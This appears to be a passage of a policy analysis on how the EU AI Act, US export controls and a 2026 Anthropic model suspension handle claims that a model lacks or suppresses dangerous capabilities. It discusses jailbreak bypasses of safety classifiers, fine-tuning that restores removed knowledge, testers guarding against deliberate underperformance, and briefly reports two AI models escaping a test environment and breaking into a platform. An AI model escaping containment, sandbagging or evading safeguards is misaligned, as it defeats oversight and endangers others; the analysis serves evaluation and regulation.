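| Article 52 | The model passed the computing threshold but poses no systemic risk | The Commission | No duties under Article 55 |
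| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | The remaining risk is acceptable | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | It can release the model |
| Code, "similarly safe or safer" models | The model is no riskier than an earlier one | The provider, which justifies this to the AI Office | Less testing and reporting |
| Code, security commitment | The model is weaker than one that anyone can download | The provider | No duty under the Code to protect the weights from theft |
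| Article 5 | The system has safeguards against making certain sexual images | The AI Office or a national authority | The ban doesn't apply |

The simplest claim is that a model can only do narrow tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria but can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules for general-purpose models.

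### Contesting the systemic-risk label

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

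With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. If the provider does not demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments, according to the text of Article 52(3) reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

The guidelines put the burden of producing evidence on the provider, which should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size and design, the amount of training data, how it selected and processed that data, and which tools it expects the model to use. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will take into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*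 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as "qualitative and discretionary", and the guidelines indeed give no score below which a provider's arguments succeed.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. This makes Article 52 poorly suited to claims that a model lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject. Corvane, the invented developer, could prove that its model has no knowledge of how to grow virus V and still have its Article 52 argument rejected, because the model matches its leading rivals at everything else. The developer of a much less advanced model might have its argument accepted even though the model can explain how to grow the virus, but the Commission could still designate that model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

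A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this. The Commission reasons that the risk still exists and somebody has to keep assessing and reducing it. This rule clearly covers refusal filters, and probably also covers removing a capability after training.

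Data filtering is harder to classify. The guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to a model's capabilities, but the Code of Practice lists filtering as a safety mitigation. A provider could therefore use filtering to help show that its model is weak, but probably not to show that a strong model is safe. Filtering out a single subject would rarely make a model weak overall. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general tests after filtering weapons-related biology from the training data. Developers want that result from a filter, but it gives them no evidence of overall weakness to use under Article 52.

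A provider whose argument succeeds under Article 52 no longer has to do the Article 55 testing that could reveal whether its filtering worked. It makes more sense to count filtering under Article 55, where the provider can still cite it as a reason for accepting the remaining risk. Providers that paid for filtering may resent getting no credit for it under Article 52, since it is more durable than a classifier.

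Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties stop applying when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the decision. This matters most for claims based on forecasts, because a provider may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

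The Commission has been able to decide such cases since August 2025. No provider is publicly known to have brought one, though an unsuccessful or confidential attempt might not have become public.

### What a provider has to report

Most providers of leading models will instead have to argue that the risk is acceptable. They can do so by following the voluntary safety and security commitments in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Following them makes it easier to show compliance with Article 55 but isn't conclusive evidence of it. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

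A signatory first defines levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and includes at least one that its model hasn't reached. It also decides which levels are acceptable and must justify that choice. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The signatory must leave a safety margin because its tests might underestimate the model's ability and someone might get round its safeguards.

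Before release, the signatory writes a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. It has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all the test results needed to understand the risks, with the methods, the scoring and the effort made to bring out the model's abilities
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out
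- every safety mitigation, with its limitations
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

Under these requirements, the AI Office would see much of what Corvane's invented documents left out, including the fine-tuning result as well as the near-chance score. But five samples are too few to check a low failure rate. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, five random answers have only about a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it normally should when checking claims that a model lacks a capability.

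The provider should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a provider acting in good faith may send an interim version and then the full report within 15 business days. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months. The provider must also update it whenever something seriously undermines the justification, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. A new method for recovering removed knowledge using few resources would presumably also require an update.

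### How hard the provider has to test

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, checking inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting who can use it. Its example of data to filter is text that might teach a model to misrepresent its reasoning, which concerns behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. Unlearning isn't listed, but the list also covers "other emerging safety mitigations".

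Any method must be robust enough, given how the provider releases the model, against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around the model's safeguards). Proud and Fram's recovery tests showed that this condition is hard to meet when removing a capability from an open-weight model.

Samwald and colleagues also require testers to try at least as hard as the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios. Testers should use fine-tuning and tools where appropriate, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They also need enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

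The test team should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searched early and couldn't find any, or the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. A provider that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

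These standards are stricter than any in the developers' published model cards, but they leave gaps for claims that a model lacks a capability. The Code calls for large enough samples and adequate statistical power but doesn't set a number for either. It also doesn't specifically require a retrained reference model or a positive control, so a provider could follow the listed steps and still report a failed attack that gives little evidence that the capability is absent.

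### Relying on an earlier model

A provider can avoid part of this work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. To show this, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, it must have no known differences from the reference model in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably make it materially riskier.

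If the new model qualifies, the provider needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates also stop.

The comparison is reasonable for a smaller or slightly altered version of a well-tested model. It is risky when the new model scores low only because the provider used a removal method such as RMU. The third condition should catch this case only if somebody has run a recovery test. The Code does require providers to run the benchmarks under its general rules for model evaluations and to leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors.

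The reference model may have had little testing. Normally it must have gone through the full assessment, but a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one if there is no reasonable ground to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights if another company made it. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

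The security exemption also relies on a comparison. A provider doesn't have to follow the Code's measures against theft if its model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights are public, the reasoning being that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. Corvane's model might be worse than a downloadable rival at mathematics and programming but better at virology, the only one of the three that would matter to a thief interested in virus V.

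### When a customer changes the model

The Commission considers a provider's later changes to its own model part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep its assessment up to date. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be that large.

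Recovery attacks use far less computing than that. The agency that planned to fine-tune Corvane's model on its virology library would stay far below the one-third threshold, even if the fine-tuning restored the missing knowledge. Under that threshold alone, the provider rules would not apply to the agency. But the threshold is only indicative, and restoring a weapons-related capability could count as a significant change in systemic risk however little computing it took. The guidelines don't discuss that case.

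Until someone settles the question, it is safer for Corvane to assume that it is responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. Corvane can easily foresee that a customer will fine-tune an open model on medical papers, and the Code already requires safeguards that withstand such training. If customers fine-tune the model on Corvane's servers, Corvane may count as the modifier, because it still controls the weights.

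When a modifier passes the threshold on a systemic-risk model, the new version also counts as having high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the duties under Article 55.

### The ban on systems that make intimate images

The 2026 amendments added a ban aimed at "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the national governments, introduced the ban in March 2026, and the Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on intimate images made without consent. The amendments were adopted on 8 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*,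 2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which prohibits selling, putting into service or using a system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second point covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cuatrecasas notes that editing an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

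The political agreement was narrower than those words, which on their own might seem to cover any image generator that somebody could misuse. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covered systems sold for the purpose of making such images, systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and those who deploy a system. For a general tool such as Grok, the case will usually depend on whether its safety measures are reasonable.

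A provider therefore doesn't have to show that its model can't make the images. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate technical safeguards. Both are forms of suppression, which Article 52 wouldn't accept as grounds for an exemption. The difference makes sense because Article 52 determines whether a provider needs supervision at all, while compliance with the ban depends on whether the provider took proper precautions.

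It is not yet settled how good the safeguards must be. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). xAI's argument in Amsterdam, that nobody can guarantee perfect protection, should carry more weight if the standard is reasonable measures. But it would be hard to call safeguards reasonable if they failed as often as Grok's did in the Reuters tests. A provider would have a stronger case if it presented failure rates under persistent attack, comparisons with rival products, and records of how quickly it found and fixed problems.

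Abuse detection doesn't come with the weights of an open-weight image model, so the provider needs a safeguard that stays in the model. Leaving abuse images out of the training data may not be enough.

### Where unlearning might help with compliance

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, searched the AI Act for duties that unlearning could help providers meet. They counted only methods that change the model's weights as unlearning, which excludes output filters. They found six possible uses and a serious technical gap in each.

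| Purpose | What the model would forget | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mislabelled or outdated records | Finding them all; removing only some may backfire |
| Less bias | Data that leads to unequal treatment | Unlearning can't supply data that was missing |
| Protection of confidential data | Records that an attacker might extract | Forgetting some records can expose others |
| Defence against data poisoning | Records that an attacker planted | They often look like clean data, and current methods mostly fail |
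| Fewer harmful outputs | Weapons knowledge, for example | No list of records covers a concept, and the model may piece it together from other data |
| Copyright compliance | Protected works that it might reproduce | The model may produce something similar from other sources |

For confidential data, they consider differential privacy a better choice where practical. It adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Unlearning would mainly help providers that discover the problem after training or that build on someone else's finished model.

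Marino and colleagues would judge success by the result each duty is meant to achieve. A provider that removes mislabelled records to make a medical system more accurate should measure accuracy, and need not prove that every trace of the records is gone. That is sensible. For weapons knowledge, they suggest testing the specific behaviour the provider wants to change, for example with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The provider would also need recovery tests.

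They also identify two cases where even perfect removal might not help. If a copyright owner had opted out of having a work used for training, they assume that the violation took place during training and that removing the work from the model later doesn't cure it. Similarly, they read the rules on training data quality for "high-risk" systems, which include some hiring tools, as requiring a provider to meet them in the dataset itself. They ask lawmakers to clarify both points.

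Under the Commission's guidelines, providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrain it or make it unlearn material where they can't undo past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose what they can't remove or trace, and justify it, in their copyright policy and public summary of the training data. This disclosure is more useful to a reader than a doubtful claim of removal.

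Marino and colleagues want lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. That could be harmless when unlearning is used to improve accuracy or reduce bias, since the provider would still have to show the improvement. But it would be premature for dangerous knowledge, because testers have easily restored what removal methods seemed to delete. There is time to improve the methods for many high-risk systems, because the 2026 amendments postponed key obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (EDRi, *AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

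### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to misleading replies to a request for information, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). A provider can therefore be fined for falsely claiming in such a reply that its model lacks a capability, even if the model never harms anyone. Corvane would run a serious risk of a fine if it answered a question about virus V by reporting the near-chance score without mentioning that six hours of fine-tuning undid that result.

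The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. TIC's en la Web reports more than 30 recipients and two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency.

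Checking the answers will be harder than collecting them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. A team of that size can run recovery tests on a few important models, but for most it will have to rely on providers' reports and outside evaluators. The Commission has also said it will take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods.

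An incident in July showed how much the EU depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Office can now also get information from whistleblowers, through a confidential channel it has opened, and from companies that build products on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains that these companies can complain if they think the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. For example, a company could fine-tune a model for ordinary work, find that a supposedly missing capability has returned, and give the Office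 evidence that the provider's own tests had missed.

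## Export controls on products with a capability disabled

Export officials were assessing products with disabled capabilities long before anyone tried to remove a capability from a language model. A manufacturer may ship a router with its encryption switched off, or lower a thermal camera's frame rate so that foreign customers can buy it without a licence. Officials then have to decide whether the product still counts as having the capability.

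In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, makes many of these decisions. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology, and exporters need a licence to send many of them to certain countries. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy, shows the list as it stood on 12 August 2026. Some entries depend on a number that an inspector can measure, and others on how hard it would be for a customer to undo what the manufacturer did.

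### Encryption that nobody has switched on

The main entry for encryption, 5A002.a, covers products designed to use strong encryption, which broadly means a key longer than 56 bits or the equivalent. It applies if the encryption is usable, has been activated, or "can be activated by any means other than ...". A product can therefore contain a complete encryption program and still fall outside this entry if only a secure mechanism can turn it on.

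BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, a page of guidance for exporters, defines the mechanism for activating encryption as one that the manufacturer builds and ties to one copy of the product or to one customer. Examples are digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers. Once a customer activates the encryption, the export control entry covers the product. If the mechanism isn't secure, the entry covers the product from the start, even if no customer ever turns the encryption on.

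A correction in the Federal Register (2020), where the US government publishes new rules, replaced looser wording. The old phrase covered encryption "usable without 'cryptographic activation'" or already activated, and didn't mention whether the activation was secure. The list also controls the "cryptographic activation token", so an exporter may need a licence to send the token even where the locked product can be exported without one.

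An exemption for mass-market products also depends on what the customer can change. It covers encryption that anyone can buy in a shop or online, if the user can't easily alter how the encryption works. The exporter must give the authorities technical details on request so that they can check this.

### Slow cameras and cameras that stop working

For one class of thermal camera, the list gives three separate ways to fall outside the entry:

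- The camera takes no more than nine pictures a second (9 Hz), which makes moving objects look jerky.
- The camera has a coarse picture, a fixed lens and no eyepiece display. It must also either have no means of showing a viewable image or be designed for a single use and "not to be user modified". (Coarse means that each detector element covers a patch at least two metres wide at a distance of one kilometre.)
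- The manufacturer designed the camera to help the driver of a passenger car, and a built-in mechanism stops it working when somebody takes it out of the car.

BIS can ask exporters for details about the car camera's shut-off mechanism and about whether users can modify a single-use camera. No such provision covers the frame rate, presumably because anyone with the camera can measure it.

The frame-rate limit is easy to meet. The US Department of Energy notes that many manufacturers sell the same camera model in fast and slow versions, and that the slow version can be exported to most countries without a licence. If the versions differ only in their software, a customer might be able to restore the speed, and the exemption doesn't require the manufacturer to prevent this. An official could read "maximum frame rate" as the highest rate the camera could reach after a software change, but that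 reading isn't explicit in the list.

BIS partly makes up for this by considering who the buyer is. Exporters used to need a licence to sell slow cameras to military users anywhere except Canada. A 2024 rule in the Federal Register dropped this requirement, but only for one group of countries.

Another class of camera is exempt only if the manufacturer keeps its response to near-infrared light at or below 10 milliamps per watt, using a part designed not to be removed or modified. The camera must also contain "an active mechanism that forces the camera not to function" without that part. An inspector can measure the response, then remove the part and check whether the camera still works.

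The list also covers some products that lack a capability today but could easily gain it. Towed sonar arrays, which are long strings of underwater microphones, are covered if they can work more than 35 metres down or are "able to be modified" to do so. The list defines that phrase by features an inspector can look for, such as an adjustable depth limiter or spare wiring that exceeds 10% of the number of wires. Officials have to consider the maximum capability of certain scientific cameras with interchangeable parts when fitted with any plug-in that meets the manufacturer's specifications.

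### Chips and model weights

When an export rule relies on a number alone, manufacturers can design products to fall below it, as happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached set limits for both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped exchange speed from the test and used total processing performance and performance relative to the chip's size instead. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, though it later agreed to allow sales.

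The A800 exchanged data more slowly than the A100, as Nvidia said, and a customer with the chip could measure this. But it could still do as many calculations per second as the A100, so it kept most of the capability the government was worried about.

In January 2025 a Biden administration rule created an export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The entry excluded models whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the entry as unenforced. Some of the licence exceptions that came with the rule were still listed in August 2026.

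The amount of computing used in training is fairly easy to count, but a developer can't reduce it by removing anything from the finished model. If a developer removed all knowledge of virology from a model, the figure would stay the same, or rise slightly because of the extra training used to remove it.

The table shows how the tests in these rules would work if an official applied them to a model with its knowledge of a subject removed. None of the rules was written for such a model.

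| Rule | What keeps the product outside the rule | The same test for a model with virology removed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Only a secure mechanism, tied to a copy or a customer, can activate it | Nobody but the developer can bring the knowledge back; refusal training would fail, because an outsider can undo it by fine-tuning |
| Slow thermal camera | The maximum frame rate is 9 Hz or less | The model scores below a set mark on a virology test, whatever happens after fine-tuning |
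| Camera with limited infrared response | The response is below the limit, and the camera stops working if someone removes the limiting part | The model scores below the mark, and fine-tuning it on virology ruins it for everything else |
| Towed sonar array | The array works only at shallow depths and lacks the listed features that would allow a change | The model lacks the knowledge and any listed feature that makes recovery easy |
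| AI chip | Performance is below the limits | A general measure of the model's ability is below a limit; removing one subject would hardly affect it |
| 2025 rule on weights | Training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Removal makes no difference |

The infrared camera test is the most useful one for an open-weight model, but published removal methods are far from passing it. In Proud and Fram's experiments, a little fine-tuning restored much of what a model's developers would have wanted to remove, and the model still worked.

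### One model under two names

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a language model that had a safeguard restricting a dangerous capability. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

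Fable's classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead, and Anthropic said it would tell the user. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had no such restriction on cybersecurity.

Anthropic didn't claim that Fable's weights lacked the ability to hack. It wrote that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage. Its claims at launch were about the product:

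- In its own hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress.
- In an outside partner's tests, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or evading defences. Adding any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques made no difference.
- Outsiders who tried for more than 1,000 hours to win a reward found no "universal jailbreak", a method that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards.

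Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. It aimed to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days.

Anthropic didn't give the number of requests behind the partner's result, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Single messages are also an easy test for a safeguard. The GAO's investigators got their attack plans from four chatbots by persisting after the first refusals. The UK institute's partial success after a brief attempt is more informative than the 1,000 hours that people seeking the reward spent without success, because nobody knows how skilled those people were.

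The safeguards also made Fable hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it fell back to Opus 100% of the time, so a tester who recorded the score as Fable's would have been measuring Opus. On a hacking test, a low score obtained this way would have looked like evidence that Fable lacked the skill.

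### The order of 12 June

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie writes that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

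Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

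Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the directive's stated legal basis only as "national security authorities". The letter gave no details of the security concern. Export controls can apply to people inside the country because giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". The directive was separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models.

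Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that account for users' nationality.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the flaws the report described were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

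### Release in two stages

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. He wrote, in a letter quoted by Reddie, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

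The government therefore released the version with fewer safeguards first, while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, remained unavailable for several more days. This order suggests that officials were worried about who could use the capability, rather than wanting to keep it out of use altogether. They knew which organisations were on the list, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted them after reviewing the national security concerns. The public evidence for the decision comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocks the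 technique "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

### What "over 99%" measures

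The figure measures how often the new classifier stops attempts that use one particular technique. It doesn't cover other techniques or what the underlying model can do when a request gets through.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts. By the 3/n rule, showing a block rate above 99% would take about 300 independent attempts with no misses. If one attempt got through, it would take about 470. Testers should vary the technique and the code it is used on, ideally with versions written by people who didn't help train the classifier.

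Even at a true rate of 99%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic might suspend the account after a long run of blocked requests. So the figure is more reassuring when a company monitors its users closely.

A block rate also has to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every programming request would stop the technique 100% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one, but doesn't say how much more often.

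CAISI's judgement is valuable because its researchers work for the government and tested the safeguards themselves. But Anthropic reports it in a single phrase, without the researchers' methods or the number of hours or attempts. The phrase covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If the safeguards were already extraordinarily strong when the government ordered Fable's suspension, CAISI's judgement alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind or show that the new classifier made a large difference.

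Anthropic offered better evidence on whether the bypass was dangerous. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. So an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable for those tasks.

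This comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Weaker models could find them too, so finding them doesn't show whether the bypass also unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Testing that would require using the bypass on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is true of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but Anthropic didn't describe a test of this kind.

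### The arguments for and against the order

The government has explained little of its reasoning in public. According to Reddie, officials had learned of a bypass that might allow attackers to use Fable for cyberattacks. Anthropic's own claims gave them grounds for concern. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was Mythos 5 behind a set of classifiers. On 12 June, officials couldn't know the extent of the bypass, and they could reverse a suspension within days but not a successful attack on a power grid.

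That is a good argument for a short pause while experts examined the report, but a weaker one for an order that gave no details and also cut off Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected defenders. The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so officials had more evidence than Amazon's report.

Anthropic mainly argued that a bypass can be harmless. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, so a user who gets past them may get only harmless help, such as with routine debugging. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow ones, which produce something harmful, and universal ones, which allow a whole class of harmful behaviour. It considered every bypass of Fable reported by 30 June to be minor.

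Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's evidence.

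Such a scale would give officials a better basis for action than the existence of a bypass alone. But a developer whose product is at risk shouldn't do the scoring. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, which would let officials do some of the scoring themselves.

Infosecurity Magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban. The suspension hurt defenders directly, since it took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to secure their software. Anthropic said that defenders make daily use of the level of ability shown in Amazon's report.

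The legal objection is that nothing may have been exported, because Anthropic's weights stayed on servers and foreign users could only send questions and receive answers. Reddie points out that export law was developed for goods, software and technical information that move between countries, whereas with a hosted model only access to its abilities crosses the border. It is still debated whether existing law covers such access, or treats a foreign user inside the United States as receiving a deemed export.

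The answer would affect what evidence counts. A classifier is relevant if the controlled item is access to the model's abilities, because it limits what users can get, but not if the controlled item is the weights, because the classifier isn't transferred with them. Reddie also warns that no developer can meet a standard that requires a model to be impossible to bypass, so a regime with that requirement might rule out useful frontier models.

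### What a claim of removal would have had to show

The dispute was about access to a capability. Nobody argued that the model behind Fable couldn't find software flaws, and the government restored defenders' access to Mythos 5 because that ability was useful to them.

Anthropic came closest to making an absence claim on 30 June, when it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" and gave the strength of its safeguards as the reason. That is a claim that the capabilities are suppressed, and it holds only while the safeguards work. Anthropic can also change the safeguards without retraining the model. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August, describes how adjusting the classifiers widened access to the model's biology capabilities. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

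In terms of the encryption rule, Mythos 5 resembles a product that the manufacturer has activated for a particular customer, and Fable 5 resembles the same product before activation. A bypass is like a way to activate the product without the manufacturer's key. Under the wording of 5A002.a, one such way might be enough to make the product subject to control, however often it fails. Fable and its competitors would have had great difficulty meeting that standard, since Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses. The Commerce Department seems to have accepted a less strict standard, since it lifted the order after Anthropic improved the classifier, but Anthropic's account includes no threshold that other developers could aim for.

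If Anthropic had instead claimed that it had removed from Fable's weights the ability to write exploits, a block rate would have been no evidence of that. Testers would have had to switch off the classifiers and make sure Opus 4.8 wasn't answering in Fable's place. They could have used the hacking tests from the launch, one of which measures how often a model manages to run code of its choice by attacking Firefox.

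Mythos 5 would have given testers an unusually good positive control. They would then have had to run recovery tests on Fable and, for comparison, on a similar model that had never seen exploit code. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could fine-tune it, even if its users could not.

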